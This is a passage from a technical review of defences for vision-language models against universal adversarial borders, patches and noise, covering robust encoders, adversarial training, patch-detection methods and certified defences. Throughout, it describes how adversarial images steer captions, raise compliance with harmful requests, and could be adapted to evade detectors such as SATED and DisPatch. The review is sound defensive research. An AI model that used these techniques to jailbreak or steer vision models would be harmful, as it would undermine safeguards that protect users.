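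ΔLLaVA appears to read text in clean images better than LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, but image size may explain the difference. In a separate test on TextVQA, an ordinary encoder for 336 by 336 images scored 46.1% and ΔLLaVA scored 45.1%, a very small drop. Δ²LLaVA-8 fell further, to 38.9%.

Robust-LLaVA lost about 20 points on clean TextVQA images. Its encoder was trained last on ImageNet classification, which rarely depends on reading, whereas ΔCLIP trained on captions throughout. This may explain the difference, though neither team tested it.

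### Noise beyond the training limit

Universal perturbations are commonly limited to 16/255, four times the limit most of these encoders were trained on. Chen and colleagues' comparison of defences includes R-LLaVA-G, a robust LLaVA variant. It seems to be the Robust-LLaVA model in the table, since the scores nearly match. At 4/255 it kept a caption score of 76.54, against 14.95 for the undefended model. Its score fell to 14.66 at 16/255 and to 2.28 at 32/255, barely above the undefended model's 1.70. On clean images, its TextVQA accuracy was 25.26%, down from 48.61% for the undefended model.

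SmoothShift did far better at 16/255, but that comparison tested it only on images optimised on the undefended model. R-LLaVA-G's low scores seem to come from attacks on its own weights, because images made for ordinary CLIP have little effect on robust encoders.

Steering also becomes possible again at 16/255. Wang and colleagues tested the six target sentences with ten images each, and the attack succeeded in 65.0% of attempts on FARE-4, 26.7% on TeCoA-4 and 3.3% on Δ²LLaVA-8. TeCoA-4's lower rate than FARE-4's may not mean that it is better defended. Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA's model makes less use of the image, which would weaken both the attack and the captions. At 4/255, where none of these models produced a target sentence, TeCoA-4's captions scored 65.2, compared with 107.8 for Δ²LLaVA-8.

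The noise looked different on the most robust models. At 16/255, the attacked images for Δ²LLaVA seemed to contain parts of the target sentence as visible lettering, because faint texture no longer worked. An attacker who can use the full colour range in a border could write text there from the start, and a model that reads well would read it.

The jailbreaking results are more encouraging. Schlarmann and colleagues optimised one image for each encoder and noise strength to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests, then tested each image on 40 requests, so the images are universal over prompts. Without noise, LLaVA complied with 12 to 14 requests, depending on the encoder. With noise of 32/255, it complied with 28 using ordinary CLIP, 16 using FARE-4 and 14 using TeCoA-4. At 64/255, the figures were 36, 23 and 23. The retrained encoders still helped at 16 times their training limit, although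 Schlarmann and colleagues warn that a better attack might do more damage.

### One pattern shared by all images

These methods compute new noise for every training picture, but a universal attacker has to find one pattern that works on all of them. For any given weights,

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta_x}\ L(f_\theta(x+\delta_x),y)\Big],$$

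because each picture's own worst noise does at least as much harm as a shared pattern with the same limit. Per-image training therefore also limits the damage from universal noise. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) found it surprisingly effective for this purpose on image classifiers. But it prepares the model for stronger attacks than a universal attacker can make, and pays for this in clean accuracy. Shared adversarial training computes one pattern for each group of pictures instead, and reached high robustness against universal perturbations at a smaller clean cost.

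*Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) keeps a single pattern throughout and solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

Each round works as follows:

1. Add the current pattern to a batch of pictures.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss.
3. Adjust the pattern to raise the loss, and clip it to the limit.
4. Carry the pattern over to the next batch.

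Per-image training with ten attack rounds, as in TeCoA and FARE, computes eleven gradients per batch, ten for the noise and one for the weights. Universal training computes only two per batch, because it continues the attack from earlier batches.

The adversarial pattern used in training has to keep changing as the model's weights change. According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), training on fixed patterns computed in advance brings only marginal improvement, while computing a new universal pattern from scratch for every batch takes too much computation. This is consistent with the 2016 experiment, in which a network trained on a pool of ten patterns was still vulnerable to a new one.

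These universal methods were developed for image classifiers. To apply them to a VLM, the defender would also have to sample questions at random, or use the shared pattern in FARE's loss, which requires no questions or answers.

### From faint noise to borders and patches

The main experiments on the robust VLM encoders use noise over the whole image, so we have to infer whether the encoders also resist patterns confined to part of the image. As a rough estimate, if the model's output depended linearly on the pixels and equally strongly on each one, a pattern that changed a share $p$ of the pixels by $c$ steps could shift the output as far as whole-image noise of $pc$ steps.

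By this measure, a 6-pixel border on a 336 by 336 image, with changes of 127 steps, is equivalent to noise of about 9/255. The four 20 by 20 corners on a 300 by 300 image are equivalent to only 2.3/255, which is within the range FARE-4 was trained on. Noise of 8/255 lowered Robust-LLaVA's caption score to 57% below its score on clean images, and Δ²LLaVA-8's to about 25% below. A border might do similar damage, or somewhat less if the same border has to work on every image.

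This calculation is probably too optimistic about small patches. In Parekh's attack on BLIP, pixels that filled whole cells mattered far more than scattered ones. FARE's loss also constrains the encoder only near real photographs, and a cell full of high-contrast colours lies far outside that region. The lettering that appeared in attacks on Δ²LLaVA suggests another limit, because a defender who wants the model to read signs can't train it to ignore all writing.

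Adversarial training on faint noise probably makes confined patterns harder to find, but relying on it to stop them would be unwise. Protection can fade quickly beyond the training limit even when the layout stays the same, as Robust-LLaVA's collapse at 16/255 shows.

A direct test would be fairly easy. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) optimised universal patches against three ordinary CLIP models, and on small photographs from CIFAR-10 the patch severely disrupted one encoder's vectors. A tester could optimise a new patch for FARE's encoder in the same way, since its weights are public. The encoder also fits into LLaVA-1.5 without further training, so the tester could optimise a border against the whole VLM too.

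### Training on borders and patches

The obvious remedy is to put confined patterns into the training. With the mask $M$ from the earlier formula, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y,M}\Big[\max_{\delta\in[0,1]}\ L\big(f_\theta((1-M)\odot x+M\odot\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

For each batch, the defender picks a random layout and position, fills the masked pixels with random colours, and attacks by changing only those pixels. The defender then updates the weights towards the correct answer, as before. The pattern no longer has a small limit per pixel, so the attack needs larger steps. Ten steps of 1/255 can change a colour value by at most 10/255, but going from mid-grey to black or white takes about 127/255. Ten steps of 13/255 would cover that distance.

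Patches at random positions are easier for the model to resist than those in a real attack such as HardPatch, which picks its positions. The defender can try several positions for each picture and train on the most damaging one, but each extra position adds computation. Pasting in unoptimised random noise or pieces of other pictures takes much less computation. This should train the model to cope with hidden areas, but probably not with an attacker's optimised colours, since training on fixed patterns achieved little.

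Universal training suits borders especially well because a border always occupies the same pixels. The defender can store one frame of 7,920 pixels and refine it from batch to batch. For patches, the defender can store a small tile and paste it at a new position each time, much as Bailey and colleagues did for their attack. Keeping several patterns and restarting some from random colours would make it harder for the model to learn the weaknesses of just one.

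FARE's loss looks promising here because it would pull the vector for the bordered picture back to the original, directly penalising the dominant shift that *Semantic Router* relies on.

A training border hides little of a typical photograph, but a patch may cover what the question is about. If a patch covers the number on a price tag, training the model to give the correct answer anyway would teach it to guess. The defender should leave out such cases or train the model to say that it can't see what the question asks about. The same applies to screenshots where the border covers menus or buttons.

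## Can a defence find the altered region and remove it?

A border or patch leaves most of the picture unaltered, so a defender can try to find the attacker's pixels and delete them. Researchers have built many such defences, nearly all for image classifiers and object detectors (models that draw a box around each object they recognise). None of the results below measure how well a defended VLM answers questions.

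### Locate, mask and fill

These defences work in three steps:

1. Score every pixel or region by how suspicious it looks.
2. Turn the scores into an estimated mask $\hat M$, with a 1 for each pixel to remove.
3. Replace the masked pixels with a fill $g$ and pass the result to the model.

With $x'$ for the attacked image, the model receives

$$\hat x=(1-\hat M)\odot x'+\hat M\odot g .$$

If $\hat M$ covers the whole pattern, none of the attacker's pixels reach the model, so the pattern's contrast no longer matters. The covered region can be filled with plain black, a smooth continuation of the surroundings, or new content from a generative model.

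Studies often count a patch as found if the mask covers at least half of it, which is a lenient standard for a border. Half of a 6-pixel frame on a 336 by 336 image is 3,960 pixels, more than twice the 1,600 pixels that *Semantic Router* used in its four corners. The remaining half of an ordinary border might have no effect, but an attacker who expected to lose half could train the border to work with only half left.

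### Texture and compression history

Jedi, a defence from 2023, looks for regions where the pixel values are unusually hard to predict. It measures this with entropy. For a small window of the image,

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v ,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the window's pixels that have the value $v$. Many optimised patches look like coloured static and have higher entropy than sky, skin or walls. Jedi keeps the windows above a threshold based on clean images, completes the outline with an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it), and fills the region in. *SpaNN* (2025) includes a version that works as an alarm. A classifier labels the image before and after the fill, and a changed label counts as an attack.

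This method doesn't depend on the number of patches, but each one must fill most of a window. In a 50-pixel window at the edge of the image, a 6-pixel border fills only 12% of the area, and a 14 by 14 square fills 8%. High contrast also doesn't guarantee high entropy. A window with 32 equally common shades has an entropy of 5 bits, while a pattern made only of black and white pixels can't exceed 1 bit. An attacker could therefore make a conspicuous border that has lower entropy than grass.

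Published results for Jedi differ widely. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, report that Jedi detects about 90% of patches and undoes up to 94% of successful attacks. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, found that Jedi located only 9% of noise patches of 75 by 75 pixels and 41% of those of 100 by 100. They were comparing Jedi with their own defence, and they say that its settings are hard to adjust.

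Three studies tested Jedi on Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, against the same type of printed patch for hiding people. They measured detection by mean average precision (mAP), which falls with both missed objects and false detections and is 100 for a perfect detector. With Jedi, mAP rose from 50.4 to 61.4 in Jing and colleagues' study, and from 57.9 to 60.1 in a later study by the same group. In Ma, Aldeen and colleagues' *DISPATCH* (2025), it rose from 51.0 to 84.2. A defender would have to tune Jedi on borders before relying on it against them.

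#### Independence from the surroundings

Jing and colleagues' defence, PAD, relies on two signs that a region came from somewhere else. The first is that the region's contents are hard to predict from its surroundings. PAD measures this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one window reduces uncertainty about the next. Neighbouring pieces of grass resemble each other, so they share information even though grass may have high entropy. The second sign is a different compression history. When PAD recompresses the image as a JPEG, regions previously saved at different quality settings change by different amounts.

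PAD combines the two measurements with equal weight and keeps the top fifth of the values. It then erodes the resulting map to remove thin or isolated areas. SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, outlines every region in the picture, and PAD blacks out those that lie mostly within the remaining areas.

PAD needs no examples of attacks and places no limit on the number of patches. With Faster R-CNN, it found all the noise patches, 65% to 86% of the printed ones, and 31% to 81% of patches designed to look like natural images. It hardly changed detection on clean images.

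The defence may miss thin borders, which Jing and colleagues didn't test. Erosion with a tool wider than 6 pixels would delete a 6-pixel strip from the map, unless the earlier windows had already widened it. Small squares could disappear in the same way. Even if the border survives, SAM has to outline it separately from the photograph. Jing and colleagues also expect the compression clue to weaken when a camera photographs a printed patch, because the patch and the scene then go through the same processing.

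### Learned outlines and repainting

SAC uses a segmentation network trained on attacked images to find patches, then completes the outline of each one. It works if new patches resemble those in the training set. In Jing and colleagues' tests, it found every noise patch, but for five of the six natural-looking patches it found at most 1.3%.

A defender could add borders and small squares to the training images. A border is easy to learn because its position is fixed, but the network might then flag anything along the edge of an image, including an ordinary frame, so the training set would also need images with harmless borders.

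Diffusion models provide another way to find a patch. DIFFender uses text prompts to guide a diffusion model, both to locate the patch and to restore the picture. DisPatch, the defence from Ma and colleagues, repaints the whole image and looks for the parts that changed most:

1. Resize the image to 512 by 512 pixels and divide it into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 squares.
2. Hide the white squares and have the diffusion model fill them in from the black ones. Do the same with the colours swapped.
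3. Combine the two sets of repainted squares into a new image $\tilde x$.
4. Compute the colour difference $D_{ij}=\|x'_{ij}-\tilde x_{ij}\|_2$ at each pixel and smooth the result.
5. Split the pixels into a low-difference and a high-difference group with k-means, which assigns each pixel to the nearer of two averages.
6. Replace the high-difference pixels with their repainted versions and keep the rest.

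Unlike the whole-image purifiers, DisPatch leaves much of the original picture unchanged in its last step. Across three detectors and three types of patch, it raised the average mAP under attack from 68.6 to 89.3. PAD reached 87.2, but it took over a minute per image, compared with 0.32 seconds for DisPatch.

DisPatch should handle a high-contrast border reasonably well. The 6-pixel frame becomes about 9 pixels wide after resizing, narrower than one 16-pixel checkerboard square. When the model repaints an edge square, the squares on either side still contain pieces of the border, so it may continue the border's general appearance. It is unlikely to reproduce the exact pixels, so the difference between the original and the repainted square should stay large. A 14 by 14 square patch grows to about 21 pixels wide and should also stand out, while single scattered pixels would mostly disappear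 in the smoothing.

Patches of unequal contrast could be harder to remove. If clean pixels differ by about 0.1 after repainting and the attacker adds a decoy patch that differs by 0.8, k-means would put the boundary near 0.45. A second patch that differs by only 0.3 would then stay in the image. Nobody seems to have tried this attack.

Ma and colleagues tried patches optimised to look the same after repainting. These got past the detection step more often but were much weaker. Even without a defence, YOLOv3's mAP was at least 76.1 under the adapted version of one attack, compared with 49.8 under the original. With DisPatch, it stayed above 90. The goals of evading detection and fooling the object detector conflicted throughout nearly all of the optimisation. But Ma and colleagues tested only three weights for the evasion goal, and a smaller weight might have kept more of the attack's strength.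 They also trained the patch to avoid being flagged, but didn't train it to fool the object detector after the repair.

#### More than one patch

ObjectSeeker is a defence with a mathematical guarantee that covers only one patch per image. Ma and colleagues tested it with a patch on every person, so most of their images contained several. With Faster R-CNN and one type of patch, mAP was 51.0 with no defence and 18.4 with ObjectSeeker. They attribute the poor results to the extra patches. Jing and colleagues also found that ObjectSeeker often did worse than no defence when there were several patches. A defender who tests with only one patch could therefore install a defence that makes an attack with four corner patches more damaging.

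Defences that don't limit the number of patches can still miss some of them. If a defence found each of four corner patches 85% of the time, independently, it would find all four in about 52% of images.

### Asking a multimodal model

People can often spot a patch because it makes no sense in the scene. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SATED, which uses a VLM to make this judgement. The prompt describes a patch as a region of limited area, with an adversarial purpose, that doesn't belong to the scene and differs from it in style. A version of Qwen2.5-VL scans the picture for candidates, then reconsiders any that have a plausible connection to their surroundings. It outputs an explanation, a box and a point for each remaining candidate, along with an instruction for repainting. SAM 2 turns the boxes and points into masks, and an image-editing model fills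 in the masked areas.

SATED uses a VLM to locate the patch, but the models it protects in the experiments are object detectors and segmentation models, which label every pixel. SATED raised Faster R-CNN's mAP above 90 for all eleven patches in the main comparison. On one natural-looking patch, mAP was 90.7 with SATED and 72.1 with PAD.

A border is an awkward case for SATED because the smallest box around a frame is the whole image, and a point in the middle of that box lies on the clean photograph. SAM 2 could then select the subject of the picture for removal. To avoid this, the VLM would have to place its point on the frame or return the frame as four strips. Several small patches fit the format better because each can have its own box. SATED found 65% to 85% of the patches in scenes that often contained more than one.

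The locator VLM may also mistake a strip of coloured noise for decoration. Its instructions about context help it to keep faces and shop windows, but they could also lead it to keep an adversarial frame. The locator is also open to attack, since *Semantic Router*'s frame works on Qwen2.5-VL. An attacker could optimise one border both to make the locator report no patch and to steer the VLM behind it. Jing and colleagues state that an adaptive attack on SATED had almost no effect, but they give no figures and don't describe the attack.

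### Patches that blend in

Most of these methods depend on the patch standing out. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) tests a patch designed to blend in. The attack places it where the classifier is sensitive and the picture has a lot of texture. It starts from the original pixels and changes all three colour channels by the same amount, which keeps the basic colour, while penalising changes that people would notice. In a study, 28 participants, most of them familiar with adversarial images, picked out the attacked picture in 4.2% of cases.

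Dutta and Zhang added an 84 by 84 pixel patch, covering 14% of the image, to each photograph to make ResNet-50 (an image classifier) classify it as a toaster. They made the patches without considering any defence, then passed the images through six defences. The table gives the attack success rate. Google Patch and LaVAN are older, conspicuous patches. MPGD is ordinary projected gradient descent inside the patch, with each pixel value changed by at most 16/255.

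| Attack | No defence | Jedi | Jujutsu | SAC | DW | DIFFender | DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Patch | 99.1% | 46.8% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 35.5% | 33.2% |
| LaVAN | 100% | 50.9% | 0.3% | 3.8% | 54.0% | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| MPGD | 97.8% | 68.2% | 95.1% | 11.6% | 79.0% | 95.7% | 92.1% |
| IAP | 99.5% | 78.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 89.8% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

*Jujutsu* (2021) and DW both use saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the classifier. They stop the Google Patch almost completely, but the map's strongest point lay outside the IAP patch in 54% of the ResNet-50 images. DiffPAD, which combines super-resolution with repainting, also does far worse on the inconspicuous patches.

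The MPGD results suggest that lower contrast is often enough to get past a defence, even without IAP's careful placement. The exception is SAC, which stops nearly nine in ten MPGD patches but none of the IAP patches. It may catch the MPGD patches because its developers trained it on noise from projected gradient descent.

A universal attacker can't copy IAP directly, because one fixed pattern can't follow the texture of pictures the attacker has never seen. The attacker could still lower the pattern's contrast, but a 6-pixel border with a limit of 16/255 makes only 7% of the total change that whole-image noise with the same limit makes, which may not be enough to steer a VLM on new photographs. IAP was also less effective with a smaller patch on another classifier, where its success rate was 99.4% when the patch covered 14% of the image and 72.2% when it covered 2%.

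A defender could make attacks even harder by combining locating and filling with purification. Locating and filling works best on high-contrast patterns, but an attacker who lowers the contrast to avoid it may produce a pattern faint enough for purification to remove. Dutta and Zhang didn't test such a combination.

### False alarms

Jing and colleagues wrote *False Positives Matter* because detection scores can miss the damage a defence does to the rest of the picture. PAD and other defences had blacked out faces and shop windows in street scenes without affecting the detection of pedestrians. But a user might well ask a VLM about those faces or shops.

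The table gives their results for two patches. A patch counts as found if the mask covers at least half of it. An image has a false alarm if the wrongly flagged pixels exceed 10% of the correctly flagged ones. NutNet uses an autoencoder to find blocks that don't look like ordinary image content.

| Defence | Flower: patches found | Flower: images with false alarms | P1: patches found | P1: images with false alarms |
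|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.1% | 5.9% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Jedi | 5.2% | 14.6% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| PAD | 55.2% | 87.5% | 71.0% | 93.1% |
| NutNet | 85.4% | 99.7% | 7.7% | 95.1% |
| SATED | 84.8% | 1.0% | 81.4% | 1.0% |

Jedi and SAC raise few false alarms here mainly because they flag very little. PAD's false-alarm rate is high partly because it keeps the top fifth of its map even when the picture is clean and relies on later steps to discard the errors. DisPatch has a similar weakness because k-means always produces two groups, so every image has some pixels in the high-difference group.

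None of these studies measured false alarms on picture frames, logos, subtitles or interface elements, all of which VLMs see regularly. The signals that reveal a patch would often apply to them as well:

- A **picture frame** or decorative edge occupies the same pixels as an adversarial border, so a defence can't use position to tell them apart.
- A **logo** is often a small, colourful shape in the corner, where an attacker might put a patch. Someone usually added it after taking the photograph, so it can also have a different compression history.
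- **Subtitles** have sharp edges and little visual connection to the scene behind them. DisPatch would probably redraw the letters incorrectly, see a large difference and replace the real text with its own version.
- **Interface elements** are independent of their surroundings by design. A web page combines icons, advertisements and product photos from many sources, and PAD could treat any of them as foreign.

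SATED has the best chance of recognising logos and subtitles, because a VLM can identify what an object is. But in one published explanation, it flags objects that "appear to be digitally added", which also describes most logos and all subtitles.

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. *Jujutsu* reports detecting more than 97% of attacks on classifiers, with false alarms on 0.67% of clean images. Suppose a service receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are attacked. At those rates, it would catch at least 97 attacks and wrongly flag 669 clean images, so about one alarm in eight would be real. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the defence does next. Asking the user to confirm an action is a minor interruption, but deleting part of an invoice could change the answer.

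The choice of fill matters for the same reason. Ma and colleagues found that detectors classified PAD's black rectangles as objects. Generative fill looks more natural, and using it instead of black fill with SATED raised mAP on one patch from 83.8 to 90.6. But it could add a plausible word or price to an image meant for a VLM, and the user wouldn't know that part of the picture had been generated.

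### Detection inside the network

A defender can also leave the image unchanged and look for the effect of a patch in the model's internal vectors. *Detect and Suppress* does this for π0.5 and SmolVLA, two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The attack is a universal patch, optimised once for each model and reused across ten simulated household tasks.

The defence has two parts. The first is a linear probe, a simple classifier that averages the internal vectors for the image and instruction at an early layer and estimates the probability $p$ that a patch is present. The second is a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each internal vector as a combination of a few "features". The researchers switched the patch on and off during trial runs and chose the feature whose strength followed it most closely. If the probe's estimate exceeds a threshold $\tau$,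 the defence subtracts part of that feature from every vector $h_r$ at a chosen layer:

$$\tilde h_r=h_r-\mathbb 1[p>\tau]\,\lambda z d .$$

Here $z$ is the feature's strength, $d$ its direction and $\lambda$ the amount to remove, usually between 0.2 and 0.3.

Detection worked well on π0.5. When the patch appeared for ten short periods in each run, the probe caught 84.9% of the attacked frames and falsely flagged 0.71% of the others. Suppressing the feature helped much less. The table shows the share of tasks completed, with 500 runs for each main setting.

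| Patch visible | π0.5, undefended / defended | SmolVLA, undefended / defended |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54.4% / 54.6% | 41.4% / 36.6% |
| Three short periods | 46.8% / 49.2% | 18.6% / 19.6% |
| Ten short periods | 26.0% / 32.4% | 6.2% / 7.6% |
| Throughout | 12.4% / 9.0% | 1.8% / 1.6% |

Only π0.5's gain of 6.4 points looks larger than chance would readily explain. SmolVLA lost nearly 5 points when there was no attack. When the patch stayed visible throughout, the defence slightly reduced success. Suppressing the feature in every frame did the same, so the repair failed and a perfect detector wouldn't have helped. A constantly visible patch is the most relevant case for a VLM that answers a question about one photograph, because the photograph always contains the border or patch.

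The probe's training also limits what it detects. A probe trained on the optimised patch flagged every frame with a patch of random noise, but only 5.7% of those with a white patch and 2.2% of those with a black one. It seems to respond to noisy texture more than to a covered area. The study includes no attack that tries to evade the probe, though one would be easy to set up because the probe is differentiable and the attacker can add its output to the loss.

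A similar probe might still flag universal borders on VLMs. On LLaVA, *Semantic Router*'s border shifts attacked images well away from clean ones, and a linear probe can detect that kind of separation. Scattered patches may be harder to detect if they affect fewer of the vectors that go into the average. A defender would have to train the probe on each layout and include clean images with frames and logos. When the probe flags an image, the system could refuse to act or ask for another picture instead of attempting the repair step that failed on the robots.

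## Can masking and voting give a guarantee?

A certified defence comes with a proof that no pattern within a stated layout and budget can change the model's output. The defender doesn't have to guess what the patch looks like or find it, whereas a defence that relies on finding the patch fails whenever it misses one. The proof covers patterns fitted to a single image, so it covers universal ones too. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, trace the interest in such proofs to a series of patch defences that looked strong until researchers broke them with adaptive attacks.

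*Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) divides the leading methods into two families. Derandomised smoothing shows the model one small part of the image at a time and takes a vote, while pixel masking hides one part at a time and compares the answers. Researchers developed both for image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels.

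### Voting over narrow bands

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Keep one vertical band of the image, $b$ pixels wide, and blank out the rest.
2. Ask the classifier for a label based on that band alone.
3. Repeat for every possible starting column. A band that runs off the right edge continues at the left.
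4. Return the label with the most votes.

An image $w$ pixels wide gives $w$ votes. A square patch $m$ pixels wide can affect a vote only if the band touches it, which happens for

$$\Delta=m+b-1$$

of the bands. At worst, the attacker moves all of those votes from the leading label to the runner-up. Each moved vote cuts the lead by two, so the result can't change if the lead is greater than $2\Delta$.

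Salman and colleagues used images 224 pixels wide and bands of 19 pixels. A 32 by 32 patch, which covers 2% of the image, touches $32+19-1=50$ of the 224 bands. A lead of more than 100 votes therefore guarantees the label, whatever the patch shows. The table shows the same calculation for other layouts.

| Layout | Bands touched | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| One 32×32 patch | 50 | more than 100 |
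| Four 16×16 patches, spread across the width | 136 | impossible |
| Four 16×16 patches, one in each corner | 50 | more than 100 |
| Border of any width | 224 | impossible |

The four small patches have the same total area as the large one, but each touches 34 bands. If no band touches two of them, the attacker controls 136 votes and can reduce the lead by 272, which is more than the largest possible lead of 224. Narrower bands would help a little. With 12-pixel bands, the patches would touch 108 bands and the guarantee would require a lead of more than 216, so the vote would have to be almost unanimous.

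Corner patches are much easier to defend against. The upper and lower ones share the same columns, and because the bands wrap around, the left and right ones act as one patch 32 pixels wide. The defender can therefore count just 50 bands, but only if the attacker cannot put the patches anywhere else.

A border defeats the vote because its top strip crosses every column. Horizontal bands don't help, since the side strips cross every row. Levine and Feizi also describe voting over square blocks, and many blocks in the middle of the picture would miss the border. With 19 by 19 blocks and a 6-pixel border, the attacker would touch only 25% of the 50,176 blocks. A guarantee is then possible in theory, but the top label would have to lead by about half of all the votes, and each block shows only 0.7% of the picture.

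An older certificate holds for any layout. The classifier sees only $k$ randomly chosen pixels for each vote, and the attacker can affect a vote only if he controls at least one of them. Levine and Feizi found that it gives poor results against patches. A 6-pixel border on a 336 by 336 image covers 7% of the pixels. With ten pixels per vote, more than half of the samples would include part of the border, so $k$ could be at most 9, which is too few for any classifier to recognise an ordinary photograph.

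#### What the bands cost

In Salman and colleagues' tests, a large vision transformer, the type of network that most VLMs use as an encoder, classified 81.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly without a defence. With 19-pixel bands, it classified 69.3% correctly, and for 38.3% of all photographs the label was both correct and guaranteed against any 32 by 32 pixel patch. Widening the bands to 37 pixels raised accuracy on unattacked photographs to 73.2% and left the guaranteed share almost unchanged, at 38.2%. In the same comparison, Levine and Feizi's original version, which used a different type of network, classified 44.4% correctly and guaranteed a correct label for 14.0%.

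Transformers suit this method because they can skip the blanked-out cells. Even so, the defended transformer took 31.5 seconds for 1,024 images, compared with 0.95 seconds for the undefended one. Using only every tenth band cut the time to 3.2 seconds but slightly lowered accuracy.

A defender can check the lead on each incoming image without knowing the correct label. If the lead on a possibly attacked image is greater than $2\Delta$, the clean version must have the same winning label, because the two images differ only inside the patch. That label may still be wrong, but the patch won't have caused the error.

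### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

A 19-pixel band leaves out more than 90% of the picture. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, hide a small part and keep the rest. They slide a square mask across the image in steps small enough that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask position covers all of it. For a 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image, their formula gives 36 positions of a 64 by 64 mask. The defence then works as follows:

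1. Apply each of the 36 masks separately and classify the 36 masked images. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority. Keep it in place, add each of the 36 masks as a second mask, and classify the results.
3. If all 36 double-masked images give the same label, return it.
4. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

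The proof assumes that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, one of the first-round masks covers it completely and that masked image gets the correct label, so the first-round labels can't all agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes the second round under the first mask that covers the patch, because no image made by adding a second mask contains attacker pixels. The defence therefore always returns the correct label.

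All three steps of this argument depend on one mask covering the whole patch. If every mask leaves even a few of the attacker's pixels visible, the predictions in the first round might agree on a wrong label, and the defence would return it.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same type of model without a defence. It guaranteed a correct label on 62.1% of photographs against any square patch covering 2% of the image. For a patch of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image, the share fell to 20.5%. Unlike the band vote, the check needs a clean image and its correct label, so these figures are estimates for a collection of test images. Xiang and colleagues don't claim to guarantee the label of an individual image sent to a running service.

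#### Several patches

To remove $K$ separate patches, the defender has to try every combination of $K$ masks. The proof requires correct answers under every combination of $2K$ masks. The table shows the number of combinations of different masks for patches of 16 by 16 pixels, where the formula gives 36 positions of a 50 by 50 mask.

| Patches | Combinations in the first round | Combinations to check for the proof | Share of the image hidden in the check |
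|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 630 | up to 10% |
| 2 | 630 | 58,905 | up to 20% |
| 4 | 58,905 | 30,260,340 | up to 40% |

Xiang and colleagues report that their most accurate setting takes 0.67 seconds per image for a single patch. At that speed, the first round for four patches would take roughly 18 minutes. A faster computer would shorten this, but the model would still have to answer correctly for every arrangement of the masks, with up to 40% of the picture hidden.

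On 500 ImageNet photographs, PatchCleanser guaranteed 63.2% of labels against one square covering 2% of the image, and 45.8% against two squares covering 1% each. Splitting the same area into two squares lowered the guaranteed share by 17 percentage points.

The shape of the patch matters too. Xiang and colleagues used masks for six different shapes to cover every rectangle up to 1% of the image in area, including long strips. The guaranteed share was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when they assumed a square. This guarantee covers a single thin strip along one edge, but not a 6-pixel border, which consists of four strips that each cover nearly 2% of a 336 by 336 image.

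### Cropping a border

For a border of known maximum width, a single frame-shaped mask covers every possible pattern, so the defender doesn't need a set of masks. The simplest way to apply it is to crop the image. If the attacker can change only the outermost $w$ pixels and the defender cuts off $w$ pixels on every side, the attacked and clean images become identical. The model then gives the same answer to both, apart from any randomness in how it generates text.

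This guarantee applies to any VLM, question and form of answer, and it needs no voting or extra calls to the model. The defender has to crop before any other processing, because resizing blends neighbouring pixels and would leak part of the border into the interior. The crop also has to match the original resolution. A frame that is 6 pixels wide after the software shrinks a photograph to 336 by 336 pixels is 36 pixels wide in a 2,016-pixel original. If someone saved the image as a JPEG after the attacker added the border, the defender should widen the crop to the next block boundary and add a small margin, because JPEG mixes pixels within each block.

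#### What the crop removes

Cropping out a wider border quickly removes more of the image. On a 336 by 336 image, cropping 6 pixels from each side removes 7% of the pixels, cropping 16 removes 18% and cropping 32 removes 34%. This can cut the address bar or scroll bar from a screenshot, or the page number or the first letters of every line from a scanned document. An agent that clicks on screen coordinates also needs them corrected for the missing strip.

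The defender could fill the strip with generated content to keep the image at its original size. The guarantee still holds if the generative model uses only the inner pixels. A purifier that redraws the border from the attacker's pixels gives no such guarantee.

Blanking out the corners is enough for corner patches like *Semantic Router*'s 20 by 20 squares. Cropping 20 pixels from every side would remove 25% of a 300 by 300 image.

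#### Moving the border inward

An attacker who knows about the crop can place the frame just inside the area that the crop keeps. On a 336 by 336 image, moving a 6-pixel frame 6 pixels in from the edge shrinks it from 7,920 pixels to 7,632, a loss of less than 4%. The crop then removes none of the frame, so the defender gains almost nothing from it.

Cropping therefore gives a guarantee only when something outside the defence confines the attacker to the edge of the image. For example, a web page might place advertisements around a photograph that the site's owner controls. An attacker who uploads the whole picture can alter pixels anywhere in it, not just at the border. A wider crop forces the attacker to move the frame further in, where it is more conspicuous. This makes the attack harder but does not prove that it will fail.

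### Votes on sentences

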